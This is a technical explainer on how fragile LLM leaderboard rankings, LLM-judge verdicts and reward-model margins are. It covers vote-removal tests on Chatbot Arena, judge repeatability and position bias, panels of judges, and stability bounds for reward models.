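Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other leaderboards and on sports results. The table shows how many votes or matches they had to remove to change first place.

| Ranking | Who or what decided each comparison | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
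| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Matches | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Rankings based on LLM verdicts weren't consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, first place was easier to change by removing human votes, but the top three were slightly easier to change by removing LLM verdicts (24 removals against 29). On MT-Bench, the LLM-judged ranking was more fragile. The basketball result shows that the problem isn't limited to language models or careless voters, since a basketball game has a definite winner.

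Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Chatbot Arena because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. It also compares only six models, so its top models may be further apart. Their follow-up supports the second explanation. Changing first place in Chatbot Arena required removing two votes from the full data, 38 after they excluded the runner-up, and 63 after they excluded the models in second to fifth place.

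The percentage of votes that must be removed to reverse a ranking also depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose A leads B by exactly two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10,000 votes, A leads 5,100 to 4,900, and removing 201 of A's wins (2%) reverses the order. With a million votes, A leads 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 2,001 wins (0.2%) is enough. The number of removals needed grows with the square root of the number of votes, so the percentage shrinks as a leaderboard grows. A ranking may therefore be statistically sound even if removing under 1% of its votes would reverse it.

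### What random losses do

Very few of the roughly 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477 would change the leader. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed first in 77 of them. When they deleted 0.1%, or about 57 votes, it stayed first in 97. On the other eight datasets in the table, randomly deleting 1% of the votes never changed first place.

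These figures also give a rough estimate of the top model's lead on Chatbot Arena. Deleting a small share f of the votes at random moves a score gap by about √f standard errors, so deleting 1% moves it by about 0.1 standard errors. If that changed the leader in 23% of trials, the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% deleted give a similar estimate, 0.06.

A lead that small is almost no evidence about which model people prefer. Even if the true lead were exactly that size, a fresh sample of 57,477 votes would put the other model first about 47% of the time. The two-vote result is therefore best understood as a sign that the models were tied.

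The rest of the ranking was much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the votes that most influenced the order of all 64 models and reversed 30 of them. The rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) fell only to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. Reversing 30 randomly chosen votes had almost no effect.

### What confidence intervals cover

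A bootstrap interval shows how much a model's score varies across redraws of the votes. Chatbot Arena ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share first place.

This rule handles near-ties better, but it also has a sharp threshold. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed the set of models that shared first place. In most of the leaderboards Huang and colleagues tested, such a change meant that another model joined the tie or a sole leader lost that status, which is a much smaller change than a reversal.

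Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring the lower-ranked model to finish with its whole interval above its rival's. This took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as reversing the scores alone. The number of removals rose from two to 19 at one boundary in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking, but from three to 342 at a boundary on WebDev Arena.

The ordinary bootstrap also assumes that votes are independent, which may be false. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data doesn't identify voters and that one person may have cast many votes. With ten votes per person and the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier for PRISM, the true standard errors would be about 38% larger than the bootstrap estimates. Without voter identities, outsiders can't check this by resampling people instead of individual votes.

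The intervals also don't show what would happen with different voters, prompts or competing models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one by ten places. The researchers didn't compare this with deleting 6.2% of votes at random, so some of the movement may be noise.

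### Lopsided preferences

Small changes can also spread from one comparison to another, especially when preferences are close to unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add up, so odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

Suppose 99% of people prefer A to B, and only 2% prefer B to C. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, and multiplying them gives odds of 99/49 for A over C, a probability of about 0.67. If the first figure came from 100 votes, changing one vote from A to B would lower it to 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, and A and C would be exactly tied at 0.50.

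Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this sensitivity. When P(B over C) stays fixed, the rate at which P(A over C) changes with P(A over B) is

P(A over C) · P(C over A) / [P(A over B) · P(B over A)].

In the example, the rate is 0.221/0.0099, or about 22. If P(A over B) were 0.50 and P(A over C) still 0.67, the rate would be only 0.9. The rates differ because the same change in probability requires a much larger change in score near 0 or 1 than near one half, and the whole change in score also applies to the comparison of A with C.

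Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate that the rate exceeds 2 for about 7% of all possible pairs of input probabilities and exceeds 10 for about 0.3%. These shares could be larger in real datasets, because people agree almost unanimously about some things, such as whether a chatbot should reveal a stranger's home address.

They then tested whether a trained language model behaves similarly. They made artificial datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third and never compared the first with the third. When they trained Llama 3 8B on these datasets with direct preference optimization, fairly small changes in the data swung its preference between the first and third animals from near 0 to near 1. But some large swings happened where the formula doesn't predict them, so the model's existing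 biases or the training process probably contributed.

The amplification is strongest when B is the only link between A and C. On a leaderboard, A and C usually have direct votes and many opponents in common, which limits the effect of an error in one matchup. Reward models are more vulnerable to such errors because they must score many pairs that nobody has compared. A developer could make a reward model less sensitive by shrinking extreme margins, but it would then understate preferences that really are almost unanimous.

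### When a small change of rank matters

Removing a handful of votes can reverse only small gaps between models, such as a five-point lead on the Elo scale. A model with that lead wins about 50.7% of votes against the runner-up, so someone who just wants a good general model loses almost nothing on average by picking the runner-up.

The reply is weaker for a company choosing a model for one purpose. Two models can tie across all of Arena's prompts but differ greatly at summarizing sales reports. Broderick warned that a company can't assume the top model will do best on its own tasks. A test on those tasks could solve that problem, but more votes on the general leaderboard wouldn't.

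Small changes also matter when money depends on which model ranks first. In a prediction market listed by Struct, with a trading volume of about $5 million, traders bet on which company would have the top model on 30 June 2026. The market used Arena's ranking and broke ties by unrounded score, so a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores could decide who got paid.

Developers have a similar incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes private testing and selective score reporting on Arena. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Arena replied that submitting the same version twice gives scores within a reasonable confidence interval, but a difference within that interval can be enough to take first place.

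Worst-case results matter most when someone can choose which votes to add. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that adding nine well-chosen votes to the Chatbot Arena data could change which model ranked first, even when the stronger model won every added comparison. So someone who could choose only the matchups might change the leader without faking a result.

### How Arena's method has changed

In July 2025, Arena replaced the bootstrap for its main intervals with a formula based on the central limit theorem, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The formula gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation, so it covers the same kind of uncertainty. Arena also began giving less weight to matchups that appear often, which widened the intervals and produced more ties.

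In November 2025, LMArena (now Arena) changed how it displays ranks. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is the one the old rule gave. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own interval.

For example, suppose the intervals for three models are 1,492–1,508, 1,487–1,503 and 1,475–1,485. The first two models each have a rank spread of 1 to 2, and the third can only be third. The raw ranking still puts only one model first, so a few votes can change the leader, but the spread shows that the first two are tied.

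Other changes deal with errors that more votes would not remove. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. If a model first competed anonymously, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. This should reduce the advantage of publishing only the best of several private versions. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two biases in a new source of votes, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation.

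Outsiders can check how much a ranking depends on particular votes, because LMArena has released the code that computes its leaderboards, along with some of its voting data.

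## Does an LLM judge give the same verdict twice?

An engineer can test the stability of an LLM judge that works from a written instruction by running it again on the same answers, reversing their order, rewording the instruction or switching to a new version of the model. These changes take the place of resampling preference comparisons, because such a judge has none of its own. If the engineer calibrates the judge against human scores, they can also use a different set of scores. Feng and colleagues varied temperature and wording, and found that a judge can be stable under one change and unstable under another.

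### Running the judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each LLM judge compared every pair of answers 50 times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict on that pair. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut this rate from about 13% or 14% for each judge to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Two single runs at temperature 1 would disagree with each other more than 13.6% of the time, perhaps on 20% of pairs. These rates include order effects because the researchers shuffled the answers.

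In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, choosing from five verdicts each time, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a tie or a loss. Repeating the whole procedure with the same orders changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

Verdicts were much steadier at temperature 0 in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026). In each of ten runs, four judges compared answers from ten language models with answers from an early version of GPT-4, on an older set of 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

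The choice of answers probably explains part of the gap between 21% and 5%. Yorke's two models were almost tied, while most of Ayyagari's candidates were much newer than the GPT-4 they were compared with. Yorke's averaging also creates more ways for an outcome to change, since a small shift can turn a tie into a win.

Newer judges also vary between runs. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each scored 15 Thai law-exam answers three times at temperature 0. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Fifteen answers are too few to rank the models, but the results show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores.

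Even at temperature 0, where a model should always write the same text, its output can vary because providers process many customers' requests together. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and rounding then makes the totals differ in their last digits. These differences change a word only when two possible next words are almost equally probable, but one changed word can change the rest of the judge's reasoning. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause but did not test it.

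One of Yorke's results fits this explanation. When asked for a verdict without reasoning, GPT-4.1 gave different verdicts across repeated runs on 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when it reasoned first. Small differences have less chance to grow in a one-word answer. However, the shorter instruction also produced many more ties, so part of the added consistency came from the judge picking a winner less often.

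### Why close calls change

As with a reward model's margins, chance is most likely to reverse a close verdict. If a judge picks answer A on 90% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time. If it picks A on 99% of runs, they disagree about 2% of the time.

Yorke tested this by measuring the strength of the judge's preference in one run and counting how often the outcome changed between two other runs. The outcome changed in 43.4% of cases where the first run was an exact tie, but in only about 5% where it showed a strong preference. Ayyagari also found that changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

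Close calls also determine how many repeats a developer needs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95% on average. If every pair had the average flip rate of about 14%, three trials would have been enough. But when a judge splits 55% to 45%, a majority of 11 trials picks the more common verdict only 63% of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, 50 trials still fell short of 95%. The developer may not need to settle such pairs, because a near-even split already shows that the judge has no clear preference.

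Most of these changes cancel out in an overall score. Between Yorke's first two runs, the verdicts on 56 prompts moved towards one model and those on 49 moved towards the other, so the score changed by about one point out of 100. A one-point change can still alter a model's rank when scores are close. Ranked against 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in three runs on the same answers.

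In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini's top five models were the same in every run, although two lower-ranked models sometimes swapped places. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari also compared the effect of the judge's randomness with the effect of the choice of prompts. When Ayyagari redrew only the judge's runs, the order of three of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ten-model Arena-Hard ranking remained uncertain at 95% confidence. Redrawing only the prompts left six pairs uncertain, and so did redrawing both. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore leave the ranking almost as uncertain. A developer who wants a more precise ranking should add prompts before adding repeat runs, but a developer who trains a model on individual verdicts has more reason to repeat them.

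### Changing the order or the wording

An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be biased by the order of the answers. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent across runs, but would reverse every verdict if the answers were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the first answer's share of wins when a judge sees every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 19.2 points, yet both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95.

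Position bias varies widely even among recent models. It was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. A small bias doesn't guarantee few reversals, though, because a judge can favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others.

Counting reversals directly avoids this problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*) counted them on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, and 32.0% of those from the small Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging a judge's results over both orders removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't show which answer is better when the verdict depends on the order.

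Rewording the instruction can also change the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges compared ten pairs 20 times under each of two instructions with the same meaning. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of those pairs were nearly even, so repeating the trials with the original wording might also have changed a few of those verdicts.

Yorke allowed for this by subtracting the rate at which outcomes change on an ordinary repeat. An instruction that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes relative to the default. Repeating each instruction changed an average of 20.2% of outcomes, which leaves 6.7 points for the new instruction. The overall score moved by only half a point, so comparing scores alone would have shown no effect.

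Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect, changing 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than expected from repetition alone. Most of these changes turned a win or loss into a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched winners. That instruction also left out the requests to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. The outcome stayed the same for 26.4% of prompts across all eight instructions and 17 runs.

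### Replacing the judge model

A new judge model usually changes more verdicts than a second run of the old one. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.18 points but 38.3% of outcomes changed. That was 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated the task three months later.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini. For faithfulness to the source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score of the three on 90% of samples. It marked down answers unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences, and running either judge again would not show which standard is right.

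Upgrading a judge doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7% when they moved from the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion. But between successive MiniMax releases, accuracy on pairwise comparisons never changed by more than 2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. As with retrained reward models, many verdicts can change even when accuracy stays about the same.

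The choice of judge can also change which language model ranks higher. Ayyagari listed 15 plausible orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge used to test them. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a large Qwen model on Arena-Hard. This could be due to a bias towards its own answers, or to a difference in how judges treat answers cut short by a length limit.

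### Repetition doesn't correct a biased judge

The clearest test of whether an LLM judge repeats its verdict is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Each judge's correlation with the human scores was still between 0.47 and 0.56, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a correlation. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and may be biased, but that wouldn't affect the 219-point gap between the two judges.

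Repeated scores from the same judge were much closer together than scores from different judges. Differences between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, while differences in judges' severity made up 16.7% and their disagreements about particular essays another 14.3%. Sunkavalli had set the temperature to 0.7, which caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

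If a judge has a constant bias b, its scores vary between runs with variance v, and a developer averages k runs, the expected squared error is

b² + v/k.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the variance but not the bias. With Sonnet 4.6's bias of 189 points and the average run variance of 1,877, the typical error is 194 points after one run and 189 after a hundred. The standard error of the average falls from 43 points to 4, so the score looks far more precise even though its typical error is almost as large. Sonnet 4.6's actual error was larger, at 243 points, because it also disagreed with the human scores about individual essays.

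Upgrading a judge to a new model version can change its bias. All five upgrades that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
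| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would score 133 points lower. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Schools can't always keep using the old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 during the study, for example.

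### Redrawing the human labels

Developers can reduce a judge's bias by having people score a few of the same essays and subtracting the average difference from the judge's scores. In Sunkavalli's data, this lowered the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with a hundred. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which no single correction can remove.

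The correction depends on which essays people scored. When Sunkavalli repeatedly drew 100 essays to correct for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the result varied with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. By the usual square-root rule, that would be about 21 points with only ten essays. The redraws changed only the essays, so they don't show how stricter or more lenient graders would affect the result.

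Some developers fine-tune a judge on preference labels instead of only prompting it. Such a judge, like a reward model, could be retrained on a fresh sample of labels, but there seems to be no published experiment that does so. In the closest one, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) trained two copies of a Qwen judge by reinforcement learning, changing only the seed. The correlation between the two judges' errors was only 0.36 to 0.39.

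The trained judges in the study were right about 62% of the time on average. If each copy was that accurate, that correlation means the copies disagreed on roughly 30% of pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found about half that rate for reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, though on different pairs. Training had barely improved the judges in this study, so a stronger fine-tuned judge might be more stable.

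### How much a panel of judges gains

Since different judges have different biases, a developer might hope to cancel them by taking a majority vote. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. The design effect that applies to many comparisons from one annotator applies here too, so n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

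n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

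The panel got 72.0% of the answers right, and the best single judge got 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. Kohli identified the best judge using the same questions, which slightly inflates its score, but that can't account for the 6.5-point gap. Weaker judges that made similar errors outvoted a better one. Giving more weight to the accurate judges recovered little of the lost accuracy.

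Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. The table shows Hossain and colleagues' results for several panels that judged the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
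| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The equivalent number of judges is a poor guide to accuracy, because in the table the panel of eleven had the most independent errors but the three strongest models were right more often.

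Panels sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and instruction to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any of its members. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another instruction for the same model.

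Asking the same judge repeatedly helps least. Yang and colleagues estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge, even at temperature 0.7, so five votes are barely more useful than one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Even judges that work differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three LLM judges were the same wrong answer as Jev's, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

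Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes. Most of the confident mistakes that Rao and Callison-Burch could check were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so the judges may have agreed on a reasonable minority view. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because they make several judges appear to share an error when all of them gave the right answer. This matters most for strong judges. If a judge appears wrong on 8% of pairs and 4% of the labels are bad, half of its apparent errors could come from the labels.

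A high error correlation therefore doesn't prove that the judges share a bias. Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. In Kohli's first test, they were correct 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A developer who sends only split votes for human review would miss all of these unanimous mistakes, so the review sample should include unanimous verdicts too.

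## What does algorithmic stability theory guarantee?

Algorithmic stability theory puts an upper bound on how much removing or replacing one training example can change a trained model. Unlike an experimental result, which describes particular models, the bound holds for every dataset that meets the theorem's assumptions. For reward models, the clearest results apply to a scoring layer trained on a frozen base with a penalty that keeps the layer's weights small. They don't extend to reward models whose whole network changes during training.

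### Definitions of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, set out the definitions that much later work uses. Let S be a training set of n independent examples, and let S∖i be the same set without example i. A training procedure has uniform stability β if

|loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S∖i| ≤ β

for every training set S, every removed example i and every test example z. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a procedure stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

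Weaker definitions replace some of these worst cases with averages:

- Hypothesis stability limits the average change in loss over random training sets and random test examples.
- Pointwise hypothesis stability limits the average change in loss on the removed example itself.
- Error stability limits the change in the model's average loss over all test examples, for every training set.

The choice of definition matters for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new text the label of the most similar training text. Removing one of n training texts can change the labels of only the test texts closest to it, on average one in n, so the classifier has good hypothesis stability. But because the label of an affected text can change, the classifier's uniform stability is as bad as possible.

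A model can satisfy any of these definitions without being accurate. For example, a reward model that gives every response a score of 0 has β = 0, because no training example can change it, but it also gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

### From stability to generalization

The main use of uniform stability is to limit the generalization gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

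gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the average gap is at most 2β. It compares a model trained on S with a model trained on S after a fresh example z′ replaces example i. Only the second model has z′ in its training data. All the examples come from the same source, so the average difference between the two models' losses on z′ equals the average gap. The two training sets differ in only one example, so this difference is at most 2β.

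The next step shows that the gap rarely strays far from its average. Replacing one training example changes the average loss on new examples by at most 2β and the average training loss by at most 2β + 1/n, so the gap changes by at most 4β + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then applies. If a quantity depends on n independent examples and changes by at most c when any one of them is replaced, it exceeds its average by ε with probability at most

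exp(−2ε² / (nc²)).

Substituting c = 4β + 1/n and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound. If β is proportional to 1/n, then 4nβ is constant and the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n.

The bound applies only to the gap between training and test performance. A reward model that scores everything 0 has no gap, because it does equally badly on both.

### A linear reward model

The theory gives an explicit β for a reward model that only trains a scoring layer. Suppose a frozen base model turns each response into a list of features φ with norm (length) at most B, and the score is the dot product of φ with a weight vector w. The margin of a comparison is then w · d, where d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, and has norm at most 2B. The developer picks the weights that minimize

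(1/n) · Σ −log σ(w · dᵢ) + λ‖w‖².

Here λ sets the penalty on large weights and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The effect of removing one comparison follows in four steps:

1. The gradient of one comparison's loss is −(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Its norm is at most 2B, so removing the comparison changes the gradient of the objective by at most 2B/n.
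2. The average loss is convex, and the penalty adds a gradient that changes by 2λ for every unit the weights move. The weights therefore need to move by at most (2B/n)/(2λ) = B/(λn) to reach the new minimum.
3. The margin between any two responses is the dot product of the weights with a vector of norm at most 2B, so it changes by at most 2B²/(λn).
4. The loss never changes faster than the margin, so β is at most 2B²/(λn).

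After the removal, the other losses are still divided by n. A general theorem in Bousquet and Elisseeff for convex losses with a squared-norm penalty gives the same constant. Step 1 also shows that the most influential comparisons, as with votes on a leaderboard, are those whose outcomes the model gives a low probability.

With B = 1, λ = 0.01 and 50,000 comparisons, β is 0.004. Removing any one comparison changes any margin by at most 0.004, and replacing one changes it by at most 0.008.

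These numbers seem reassuring, but the 2002 bound still gives no useful limit on the error rate. Bousquet and Elisseeff apply it to a clipped loss, which is 1 for a pair in the wrong order, 0 for a pair that is right by a margin of at least 1, and falls in a straight line between them. Its average is never below the error rate. At 95% confidence, the error rate on new comparisons is at most the clipped training loss plus

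0.008 + (800 + 1) × 0.0055 ≈ 4.4.

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. With the same λ, reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 96 million comparisons. The problem comes entirely from the high-probability part of the bound, because the gap averaged over training sets is at most 0.008.

Later bounds shrink the high-probability part. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák improved it in 2019, and Bousquet and two colleagues improved it again in 2020. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, quote the 2020 result, in which the gap is at most a constant times

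β · log(n) · log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ) / n)

for a loss between 0 and 1. The 2002 bound multiplies β by about 1,100 in this example, while the newer one multiplies it by about 32. The newer expression comes to about 0.14, but the statement of the result leaves out the constant. If the constant were above 7, this bound would be vacuous too.

A developer could also get a smaller β by increasing λ, but the model soon becomes useless. With λ = 10, β is 0.000004 and the 2002 bound limits the gap to about 0.01. However, no margin can exceed B²/λ = 0.1, so the model gives every response between a 47.5% and a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The clipped training loss is at least 0.9, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 0.91.

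The larger penalty doesn't make the model's verdicts much more stable either. Once λ is large, the best weights are close to the average of the vectors dᵢ divided by 4λ. Doubling λ then halves every margin and every change in margin, and reverses almost no verdicts. A small β is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the margins.

### Redrawing the whole dataset

Uniform stability concerns a single comparison, but it also limits how much a margin varies when the developer redraws all of them. Adding up 50,000 changes of 0.008 would give a useless limit of 400. Changes from independent comparisons partly cancel, though. An inequality that Michael Steele published in 1986, which Bousquet and Elisseeff include among their tools, limits the variance of any quantity to half the sum of the average squared changes from replacing each example. For the margin between two fixed responses,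 this gives

½ × 50,000 × 0.008² = 1.6,

a standard deviation of at most 1.26. The classical estimate for a scoring layer with 2,048 weights and no penalty was 0.47 for a typical pair. The worst-case limit is thus less than three times as large, although the two calculations make different assumptions.

With the same numbers, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the flip rate. If a pair's average margin across redraws is μ, a redrawn model reverses the average verdict with probability at most exp(−0.625μ²). This bound is 54% for an average margin of 1, 8% for a margin of 2 and 0.4% for a margin of 3. It therefore rules out frequent reversals of clear verdicts but not of close ones, where the retraining experiments found most of the reversals.

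These figures assume independent comparisons, which real annotators don't provide. PRISM participants supplied an average of 41 comparisons each. Replacing one such person could change a margin by up to 0.328 in this example, 41 times the limit for replacing one comparison. If 50,000 comparisons came from about 1,220 people who each gave 41, the limit on the variance would also rise 41-fold, to 66. The limit on the flip rate would then be 87%, even for an average margin of 3.

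The worst case requires all of a person's comparisons to push the margin in the same direction. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier for PRISM, the variance would rise about 5-fold instead of 41-fold. The theory can't supply the real correlation, so the developer has to measure it.

### Ranking losses and stochastic gradient descent

*Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability* (Agarwal and Niyogi, 2009) extends the theory to losses that depend on two examples at once. Each training example is one item with a numerical label, such as a document with a relevance score, and the loss counts the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. The pairs aren't independent, because every item appears in n − 1 of them. McDiarmid's inequality still applies, since replacing one item affects only a 2/n share of the pairs.

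This setting fits datasets such as HelpSteer2, where annotators score each response. When comparisons are independent, each can count as one example, and the original theory applies directly.

Agarwal and Niyogi also show why the theory requires a smooth loss. Suppose the loss depends only on which of two items is ranked first. If a procedure's ranking varies with the training set, then replacing some single training example must reverse the order of some pair, and the loss on that pair changes by the maximum amount. Under this loss, only procedures that ignore their data have useful uniform stability.

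The results so far assume that training finds the exact minimum. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch and stops after a set number of steps. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer (2016) analysed this procedure by comparing two runs that use the same random order but differ in one training example.

For a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, a step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart. A step on the example that differs moves them apart by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G is the largest possible gradient. If the run takes T steps, it meets that example T/n times on average, so the average change in the loss is at most

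2αG² · T/n.

For the linear reward model with B = 1, G is 2. After one pass through the data with α = 0.001, replacing one training pair therefore changes the loss on any pair by at most 0.008 on average. This holds without a penalty on the weights because stopping early also limits the change.

If the loss isn't convex, a training step on an example that two datasets share can widen an existing gap between the models trained on them. Hardt, Recht and Singer's bound for this case requires the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, and the bound gets weaker as training continues.

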